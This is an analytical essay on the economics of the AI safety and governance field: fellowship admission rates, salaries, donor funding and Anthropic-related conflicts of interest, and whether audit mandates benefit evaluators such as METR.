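Even at 30% growth, the field would add about 150 jobs a year, and far more people want them. The clearest records come from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) got offers. Governance was harder to enter than most technical work. Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, 17 got offers (3.8%), as did 20 of the 373 who chose technical governance (5.4%), compared with 6.4% for the largest technical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of these people received offers for a different one.

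Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about 20-fold in three years, and that admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Most of that growth came early. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists the completed applications for its last five rounds, in order, as 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210.

The final jump, of 71%, may partly reflect an easier application process, which attracts more applicants, including some who are only mildly interested. One applicant's diary, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), records 22 hours spent on an unsuccessful application to the previous round, 13 of them on separate applications to individual mentors. In summer 2026, MATS asked people to choose mentors only after they had passed two earlier stages, so the initial application took much less work.

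Low admission rates are also misleading because people apply to several programmes at once. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 40 places. Each fellowship admits 4% of its applicants, but there are 400 places in total, so if nobody takes two, 40% of the applicants get in somewhere. Pivotal, which runs another safety fellowship, estimates in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that it admits about 3.5% of applicants, and says that many programmes admit between 1% and 5%. These figures don't show what share of would-be safety researchers eventually finds a place.

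People who don't fear extinction also face this kind of competition. Tech Policy Press, which covers technology and democracy, received more than 800 applications for nine places, an admission rate of about 1%, according to its *Fellowship Program 2025* (2025).

MATS's figures do show that many more people want this work than can get it. An AI model first removed only the applications that clearly fell short of a minimum standard, about 10% of the total. MATS cut most of the others later because it had too few places. In an ordinary labour market, an employer with 17 suitable applicants for every job could offer less money and still fill its posts. MATS doesn't need to raise its stipend to attract people, which suggests that many of them would take a place even if it offered them less. The difference between what a place offers and the least they would accept is rent in the strict sense,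 although much of it may consist of training, interesting work or a chance to help prevent a catastrophe.

The competition also uses up applicants' time, which is the kind of loss Tullock described. If each of the 2,077 people whom MATS turned down spent just four hours applying, as the diarist did on the general form, together they spent about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Not all of that time is wasted, because they can reuse their answers in other applications.

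A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. In 2025 GovAI had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships, while its own research team grew from 11 to 17, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many fellows go elsewhere, including to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the British AI Security Institute. But Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. At Horizon, by contrast, over 90% of alumni move into full-time policy or government jobs.

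Personal connections make entry easier for some. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new safety team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to vet, and that hiring someone he already knows is much easier. Hiring acquaintances is common in small fields, but it puts newcomers with good ideas and no friends in Berkeley or Washington at a disadvantage. Fellowships are valuable partly because they let newcomers meet the people who hire.

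### One person in three jobs

An American lawyer with several years' experience could work for GovAI, in the compliance department of a large company, or on the policy team of a frontier AI company. The IAPP gives an average base salary of $190,000 for AI governance legal and compliance staff, and an average bonus of 17%. It has no separate figure for frontier AI companies, so the technology sector's median of $205,000 for legal and compliance staff is used here as a proxy.

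| Job | Base salary | With a 17% bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI research fellow (middle of the range) | $152,250 | – |
| Corporate AI governance, legal and compliance | $190,000 | $222,300 |
| Technology company, legal and compliance | $205,000 | $239,850 |

On these figures, a lawyer would earn about $70,000 a year less at GovAI than in corporate compliance, and about $88,000 less than at a technology company. GovAI advertised its salary a year after the IAPP's survey, so the real difference is probably a little larger.

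The last row almost certainly understates what a frontier company pays, because it leaves out equity. Kokotajlo had about $2 million of equity at stake when he left OpenAI after roughly two years. He joined before the company's value rose sharply, and few policy staff can expect the same. But if this lawyer's equity were worth a tenth as much over two years, or $100,000 a year, total pay would be about $340,000 a year, more than twice the GovAI salary.

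The result changes for people who could earn less elsewhere. A quarter of the IAPP's North American respondents had base salaries below $123,000. Someone who would earn $115,000 in compliance, or about $135,000 with the average bonus, would earn about as much at the bottom of GovAI's range. Someone without legal or technical training, whose alternative is a $90,000 job at an ordinary think tank, would gain at least $44,500. Well-paid safety jobs are therefore most attractive to generalists, while experienced lawyers and engineers mostly accept less than they could earn elsewhere. If there is a financial motive, as some critics suspect, it is most likely to be found among the generalists.

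Accepting a low stipend doesn't prove that someone is indifferent to money, because the stipend can be an investment in later earnings, as it is for a junior doctor. Suppose the lawyer takes a GovAI fellowship in Washington for $21,000 instead of three months of corporate pay, about $55,600. If the fellowship leads to a job that pays $17,300 a year more than the old one, the lawyer recovers the $34,600 difference in two years. This path is realistic, since GovAI says its alumni have gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

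### Status

Some rewards don't appear in salary figures. A 30-year-old Horizon fellow may brief a senator or help draft a federal policy, which a privacy officer on twice the salary will probably never do. Fellowships also advertise where their alumni work and which experts will mentor newcomers. People may accept a large pay cut for these rewards because they care about influence or because they enjoy being important.

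Applicants rank the programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts dozens of them into levels of readiness. It puts Horizon and IAPS at the top on the policy side, with GovAI's fellowship one level down. The post's author used an AI model to help fill in the grid and admits that the placements are partly based on "vibes", but a commenter similarly placed "more elite-tier fellowships" above the ordinary paid ones. Narrowly missing a place in a top programme also carries some prestige. According to the post, one Horizon programme invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays all their expenses.

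This prestige is partly self-reinforcing. When a fellowship becomes known for rejecting 95% of applicants, employers see a place there as a sign that someone has beaten a lot of competition, which attracts still more applicants. The admission rate can then fall even if the training is no better and no more people believe AI is dangerous. A pool of 2,000 applicants is therefore equally poor evidence for the importance of AI safety and for the charge that the applicants are after money.

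Status is harder to test for as a motive than pay, because the same job offers both influence and a chance to do good. Status also depends on the audience. A fellowship that impresses a think tank may hurt someone's standing in a White House that has shared attacks on effective altruism, while an IAPP certificate carries no such risk.

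## Who funds safety advocacy and whether the money shapes its positions

The fellowships that bring newcomers into nonprofit AI governance depend on donors, and a handful of people supply much of the money. Two of them, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, and critics infer that the groups they fund must protect the company. Donors plainly decide which groups grow, but the evidence that they have made grantees treat Anthropic leniently is weak, and some of the best evidence suggests they haven't.

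### From donors to grantees

Moskovitz and Tuna usually fund nonprofits through their own foundation, Good Ventures, with advice from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate possible grants and recommend some of them, and Good Ventures pays. Saying that Coefficient Giving "funds" a group is therefore shorthand, and it has become less accurate since Coefficient Giving began advising other donors as well.

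The Good Ventures Foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024 and had spent $377 million on charity over the preceding year, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica. Most of its grants pay for work unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets, vaccine research and campaigns for better treatment of farm animals.

Two databases built from the filings, GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* and Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, list individual grants. Their year labels are unreliable. GrantExec labels its list 2024, but the total assets it gives match the filing for the year to June 2023. Kindora labels its list 2026, but the year to June 2025 is more likely, because the list includes grants for a MATS round in winter 2024–25 and loans to organisations waiting for money from USAID, the American aid agency.

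| Recipient | Amount | Probable year to June | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $17.9 million | 2023 | Research on technology and security |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Fellows in government and think tanks |
| RAND | $10.5 million | 2023 | Policy research |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $10.5 million | 2025 | Building the movement |
| 80,000 Hours | $9.3 million | 2025 | Career advice |
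| MATS | $4.6 million | 2025 | Training safety researchers |
| RAND | $4.5 million | 2025 | Policy research |
| GovAI | $2.5 million | 2025 | Research and fellowships |

American tax law bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying. If Moskovitz and Tuna pay for lobbying, they have to do it another way, and these filings would not show it.

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several advisers separately estimate how much good each applicant would do with each additional sum. A computer program turns their estimates into proposed grants, and Tallinn or another donor makes the final decision. Some of his money has gone to groups that try to mobilise the public to restrict AI, while critics inside the safety movement say Open Philanthropy preferred to work with AI companies and national security officials.

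Donors to the AI safety movement spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Their spending produced a supply of staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The donors have since also begun to fund appeals to the public.

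### Staff in government

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies working on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's $11.8 million grant to Horizon dates from about that time. Horizon now pays an ordinary fellow $147,000 a year, including the allowance for benefits, so the grant would cover about 80 years of fellows' work before overheads.

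Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because offices want expertise they cannot afford. The arrangement still gives a donor something valuable. A senator who needs someone to explain AI gets a free adviser from a programme whose largest known backer believes AI could cause a catastrophe. But a group that worries mainly about discrimination may have no adviser to offer.

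Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Luke Muehlhauser, who has led the grantmaker's work on AI governance and policy, says Horizon's fellows regularly work with Republicans. That fairly answers the suspicion that Horizon serves the Democrats, to whom Moskovitz is a major donor. It doesn't answer Bordelon's main point, because a fellow can raise the same concern with senators of either party.

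The programme has since moved further into the executive branch. Its new AI security fellows can earn more than the career officials beside them, and they work for an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax. If donors are buying influence through these fellows, they have gained little at the top of the administration. A fellow could still affect a technical standard or procurement rule that is decided below the president's level.

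### Journalists and video makers

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms, and Open Philanthropy has been one of its donors. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which often covers organisations that Tarbell's donors also support. In a September post on X, Bass (2026) accused Tarbell of placing "AI Doom articles" in outlets such as Time, Science and The Verge.

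An editor at Time decides whether to run a Tarbell fellow's article, so a donor can't order one. But a newsroom that gets an AI reporter at someone else's expense will probably publish more about AI. In that sense the donor has bought attention to the subject, even if every article is fair. Comparing the fellows' articles with their colleagues' articles on the same events could show whether the money also affects the slant.

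Payments to video makers are more explicitly tied to subject matter. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required them to devote 60% of their output during the fellowship to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

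ControlAI, a British campaign group, had a practical reason to pay for collaborations. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's YouTube science programme, that reached an audience of 1.8 million. The sponsorship evidently did not determine Green's opinion, as he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

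### What the billion dollars includes

Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion includes funding for technical AI safety research. According to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy has funded such research even at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A critic who treats the whole sum as the budget of an anti-AI campaign may therefore be counting money that went to the AI industry.

The share of Good Ventures' money that counts as AI funding depends heavily on which grants one includes. Kindora lists 50 recent grants, worth $160.9 million. Ten of these, worth $20.4 million, or 13% of the money, mention AI in their stated purpose or go to an organisation devoted to it, such as GovAI. A broader count adds the grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which both steer people towards AI safety among other causes, and to RAND, the Center for Responsible Innovation (which works on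 AI policy) and Pattern Labs (a security firm that tests AI models). This raises the total to $50 million, or 31%.

A count of funding for safety advocacy can reasonably include or exclude grants to organisations such as RAND and 80,000 Hours. RAND studies much besides AI, and a general grant to it could pay for work on housing. But 80,000 Hours has done a great deal to staff safety organisations, and leaving it out would understate what the donors have built.

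A running total can also count the same dollar twice, once when a donor gives it to a grantmaking fund and again when the fund passes it on. It may include money that was later returned, such as some of Bankman-Fried's gifts, which had to go back to FTX's creditors. And a total that covers many years sounds larger than an annual budget. If Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion covers a decade, it averages $100 million a year across the whole field, which includes mathematicians as well as campaigners.

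Her order of magnitude is still plausible, since Open Philanthropy alone had spent roughly a third of a billion dollars on AI safety by 2023. Spending on that scale supports her claim that a few donors built much of the field, but it gives much less support to Sacks's claim that they spent $1 billion on frightening the public.

### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part in it, and Bankman-Fried invested later. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists these investments alongside personal ties. Dario Amodei once advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and Anthropic hired him, as Fortune (2025) reported.

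Zach Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received the largest grant on Kindora's list, and he has served on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. His role on the trust gives him a duty to oversee Anthropic while he runs an organisation that depends on one of Anthropic's early investors.

The financial link is harder to measure. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna said they transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling them. He would not name the nonprofit, and the New York Times put the stake only in the "billions" (report reproduced in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

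Bass says the nonprofit is Good Ventures Foundation and that the shares are worth more than $7.7 billion and make up most of its portfolio. No public filing confirms this. The latest filing on ProPublica's page covers a period ending in June 2024, before the transfer, and the summary there does not list individual shareholdings.

Bass also argues that the safety groups' funders would collapse if Anthropic did, so they can't let it fail. The filings are evidence against this, even if he is right about where the shares are. Before the transfer, Good Ventures already had enough to spend $377 million a year for 21 years with no investment returns or new gifts. If Anthropic's shares became worthless, the foundation would have less to give away than it hoped but would be about as rich as it was in 2024.

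Because the couple gave the shares away, they can no longer get richer from them. Coefficient Giving still has a reason to care about the price, because a richer foundation can make more grants, which people who work in grantmaking usually want to do. Tallinn's position is more openly tied to the industry. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, so he can give more when AI companies do well.

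### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares.

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated in October that the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price. At the listing price of $83 a share, it was worth $112 billion. Each $1 increase in the share price adds $1.34 billion to the pledge, more than three times what Good Ventures spent on all its causes in the year to June 2024. The pledge lost $12.8 billion in value when the shares fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day to $87.64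 at the close two trading days later.

The swings since then may have been larger. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported on November 28 that Anthropic's value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to closer to $1 trillion. A fall all the way to $1 trillion would cut the pledge's value by 43%.

None of this money is certain. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell.

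The employees' pledges are closer to becoming grants. About half the staff take part in a donation-matching scheme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. The business site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at a share price of $95. Weinberg pointed out before the listing, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, that shareholders bear the cost of the match.

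If 5% of that $76 billion went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $380 million a year. If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count of the field costs $250,000 a year to employ, the whole field costs $275 million a year, so Anthropic's staff could pay for all of it and have money left over. If the share price halved, they could pay for about 70%. A safety organisation that had hired in the expectation of funding at the higher price would then have a strong reason to hope that Anthropic recovered.

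Charities may get far more of the money from Anthropic's IPO than AI safety does. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes nonprofits that hope for donations to global health and animal welfare. Pollard also reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, they can leave the money in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying it out. So this money could explain what safety advocates said in September 2026 only through their hope of receiving it.

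Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into the Public Benefit Fund. The company says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it may add another 2% each time its value rises by half above a set baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the $83 listing price. At that price the fund holds $70 billion. If the price rose 50%, to $124.50, and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, to about $148 billion.

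Anthropic promises that none of these shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, which it funds separately. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it could support a think tank that writes about AI regulation without breaking that promise. A think tank that took the money would have a more direct conflict of interest than any grantee of Good Ventures, because the company it studies could stop funding it.

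### Dependence and influence

An organisation depends on a donor if losing the donor would force it to lay off staff. The donor influences it if its positions would be different without the money. Dependence makes influence possible but doesn't show that it has happened, and the field's critics often offer evidence of dependence as proof of influence.

Donors can also change a debate without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical debate among ten small groups, five want licences for powerful AI and five think voluntary standards are enough. A donor who favours licences gives each of the first five $2 million a year. Three years later, those five have researchers, press officers and former fellows in the Senate, and the other five have closed. A senator now hears from only one side, whether or not the donor owns shares in an AI company.

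The more serious accusation is that investors in Anthropic used grants to buy policy positions that protect the company. If so, their grantees would criticise OpenAI more readily than Anthropic for the same conduct, and would support rules only as strict as Anthropic wants. Groups that opposed the company would lose grants. Criticism of Anthropic would be especially rare around its stock-market listing, when it could cost investors the most.

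#### Evidence against the accusation

On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". Nolan found that prominent figures in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic in the weeks before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters.

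Criticism of Anthropic from within the safety movement counts against the view that the movement works for the company. The evidence would be stronger if it showed who funds each critic, since neither a protester without a grant nor Dustin Moskovitz, whom nobody funds, risks losing funding by speaking out.

The 2024 fight over SB 1047, a major California AI bill, is a cleaner test of whether money shapes advocates' positions. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, and the center's advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it. A grantee of one of Anthropic's early investors was therefore campaigning for a stricter rule than Anthropic wanted.

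Tallinn's record also fits badly with the accusation. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, while he was an investor in one of those companies. He may have expected no company to comply, but an investor who wanted to protect his shares could more easily have stayed silent.

Muehlhauser has answered the charge with examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies. A colleague gathered them after some people doubted that such criticism was common. The list wrongly included two Vox journalists whose section Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected it. The examples were a convenience sample, so they show that grantees can criticise the companies but not how often they hold back.

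#### Evidence for it

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he said many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Friendships and job prospects could cause that reluctance as easily as grants could.

A more specific complaint is that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign in public because it feared the effect on Anthropic. Safety advocates have circulated this claim with little evidence. One wrote that he had heard it from a few people, and another, who was sympathetic, asked for actual cases. A grantee who had lost money this way would have good reason not to say so publicly, so the absence of public accounts is hard to interpret. An email from a programme officer or a grant that ended after a campaign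 would be much more persuasive.

There is better evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences restrict what their grantmaker can support. In 2024 they announced that they would stop funding several smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of their annual giving, according to *An update from Good Ventures*, by Coefficient Giving's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argues that Moskovitz's worries about reputation have increasingly constrained the grantmaker's recommendations since mid-2023. Longterm Wiki calls his account one-sided and notes that Open Philanthropy disputes it. Habryka also has a stake, because Good Ventures stopped funding his organisation.

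Muehlhauser concedes that Good Ventures told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He says the team sends such proposals to other donors and has always found money for the good ones. In late 2024 he said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for conservative groups working to prevent an AI catastrophe, but that his team had found few worth supporting after years of looking. Critics reply that conservatives don't start such groups when they expect the largest donor to refuse them.

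These constraints matter for democracy, because a field that leans left will find it harder to persuade a Republican government. But they have no obvious connection with Anthropic's share price, and refusing to help conservatives write AI policy would be an unlikely way for Moskovitz to try to raise the value of his old investment.

### What the grantmaker says it supports

Muehlhauser says he has personally believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure when he gives weight to what other informed people think. He says his team therefore looks for whatever seems most likely to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and that it recommends work by people who criticise the grantmaker.

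He has written that people who expect extinction should argue for that view loudly, because a lack of political will is the greatest obstacle to useful action. But he credits most of the concrete progress so far to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. His examples of that progress include export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI.

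A campaigner could reasonably read this as polite discouragement. A grantmaker who thinks quiet work has achieved the most will tend to fund quiet work, and groups that want to organize mass protests will have to look elsewhere for money. But Muehlhauser's reason is a judgment about what is effective, which readers can check against the record. Coxon's post did more in two weeks to interest Congress in AI than most policy papers have, but Congress has not yet passed a law.

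How much any group needs Moskovitz's money also depends on how many other donors there are. One critic estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for AI governance, and the critic accepted that the share for AI governance could be substantially lower. Moskovitz has said he wants other people to fund more of this work. Anthropic's employees are the most likely to do so, which would shift some of the field's dependence from Moskovitz to Anthropic.

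When the restrictions on Anthropic employees' share sales end in 2027, it will become possible to test whether their money has influence. One effective altruist has proposed watching whether groups that want binding limits on frontier AI grow more slowly than the rest of the field, and whether money from Anthropic shares exceeds 40% of total funding within five years. The first comparison would be more informative. Growth can differ for many reasons, but if the groups that criticised Anthropic most in 2026 were mostly the ones without its employees' money in 2031, that pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

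### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether money changes what honest researchers conclude. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies the manufacturer did not sponsor.

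| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too imprecise to show a difference. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. The usual measures of a trial's quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, did not explain the gap. A company can get a favourable answer from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak rival or choosing a dose that favours its drug.

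Good methods and sincere researchers do not remove the effect of a sponsor, and this is the point that carries over best to think tanks, which can write a careful report on a question that a donor chose. The gap between results and conclusions also has a close parallel in policy papers, because their recommendations rest more on judgment than their data do, and a donor's preferences could influence the recommendations more.

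The 27% figure does not apply here, because a drug company profits from a favourable trial of its own product, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from Anthropic and say the company should slow down. It is unclear which result would be "favourable" to them in the same sense, since a strict law could lower the value of the donated shares and still be what the donors want. The comparison fits better when an AI company pays for a study of its own model, or if the Public Benefit Fund ever supports research on rules for Anthropic.

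A researcher could run Cochrane's comparison on AI governance. Readers who did not know the funder would judge whether each report on frontier AI recommended measures that would cost Anthropic money, and the researcher would then compare the results by funder. The researcher would struggle to find enough reports whose authors had received no money from the AI companies or from donors who invested in them.

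## Whether the proposed rules create paid work for their supporters

An organisation that campaigned for compulsory audits and then sold them would profit directly from AI rules, whereas donors with Anthropic shares could profit only indirectly. Audits are therefore the best place to look for rent-seeking in the strict sense, by checking whether those who pushed for a rule are also paid under it.

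On present evidence, there is little overlap between the rules' supporters and those paid to evaluate AI companies. METR, the evaluator that critics attack most, charges AI companies nothing. The largest known budget for evaluating a frontier company belongs to a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI and does not campaign for AI safety. METR has other conflicts of interest, however, some of them serious.

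### How a mandate creates demand

A law that requires audits makes companies buy more of them than they otherwise would. How much the auditors earn then depends largely on who is allowed to do the work. Suppose ten companies each need an audit every year, and twenty firms are allowed to bid. Competition will keep the fee close to cost, say $2 million per audit. If the regulator accepts only auditors with two years' experience of testing frontier models, perhaps three firms qualify, and they might charge $3 million. The companies then pay an extra $10 million a year, all of which is rent if the three firms would have done each audit for $2 million.

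The experience rule might still be sensible, because an inexperienced auditor could miss a real danger. But it deserves the closest scrutiny, because campaigners who hope to sell audits will try to define who is qualified to do them, whereas those who only want audits done have no reason to care which competent firms get the work.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Its law, SB 315, requires the audits annually from 2028. At the invented fee of $2 million per audit, ten companies would spend $20 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to spend ten times that per year, on average, under its voluntary partnership with Accenture, so someone seeking money from AI evaluation would do better to seek work from Anthropic than to lobby for audits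 in Illinois.

To show that rent-seeking produced the audit clause, a critic would need to identify a supporter of the bill who sells audits or plans to. METR does not fit this description well. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains how AI companies could work with METR, but adds that METR "does not accept compensation for any of this work". If METR kept to that policy, the Illinois law would bring it no fees, though a role under the law could still help it raise donations.

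A federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Government evaluators would take over much of the work METR and Accenture now do, so a private evaluator that cared mainly about its own business would probably oppose the bill.

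Individual evaluators might want the government jobs, but the main federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, while METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. An experienced METR engineer would probably take a pay cut. A policy generalist who earns $120,000 at a nonprofit could get a raise, so the bill offers the most financially to the people least qualified for its technical posts.

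### The European market

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law, before anyone can sell it. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, the company checks its own system. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and the AI in products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

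The TÜV Association, which represents German firms that do this kind of testing, lobbied for more of it while the Act was being drafted. It argued that independent bodies should check more high-risk systems than the European Commission had proposed, which would have required more companies to buy the kind of service its members sell. But lawmakers kept self-assessment for most uses, and the TÜV firms were inspecting boilers and cars long before superintelligence became a concern. They may also be right that companies are poor judges of their own products.

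In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months for most uses and up to a year for AI in regulated products. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that summer. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's plan to loosen the EU's digital laws. Those groups do not certify AI systems, so the prospect of certification fees can't explain their opposition.

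A delay affects compliance firms differently. A testing body that has already hired AI specialists loses income until the rules apply. A consultant can keep helping clients prepare in the meantime, and clients who don't know which rules will apply in 2027 have another reason to pay for advice. Opposition to a delay would therefore fit the rent-seeking charge much better if it came from testing bodies than from consultants.

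European AI law has created some paid work for METR, which also takes part in debates about such laws. METR advises the European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for the most capable models, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract, which METR discloses on its website, supplies "a small part" of its income. METR's *Updates* page lists responses to American agencies on AI accountability and on a plan to make developers report to the government, and its president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate in September 2026.

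METR also benefits, less visibly, from its own ideas. In 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, the kind of if-then framework that California has since made compulsory for the largest developers. These policies rely on tests for dangerous abilities, and METR specialises in such tests. It does not charge for them. If it did, it would look like a firm that had designed a standard and then recommended itself to apply it. Instead, it gains influence and a stronger case for funding from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

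### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he named METR as the example. He wanted the evaluators to study how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had begun to get this access. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Pledges like these create demand for evaluators even without a law. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto what they publish, as Boero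 (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

METR's terms have changed quickly. Three of its recent publications on Anthropic show how:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
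| October 20 | The misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| November 5 | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the September summary that Anthropic had been able to edit it. A reader who skipped that note could easily have thought that METR alone wrote the summary.

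The November study was much deeper, but still small relative to a company with thousands of employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, starting on August 12, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

### Gyges's objections

The most thorough criticism of the arrangement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), appeared four days after Amodei's essay and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges, who is not a free-market critic seeking less regulation, argues that METR's presence could be mistaken for oversight and make real oversight less likely. Critics in AI ethics make a similar argument about voluntary standards.

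#### Friends and housemates

Gyges considers METR's social ties the most serious problem and cites a report in which METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks the same standard would require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

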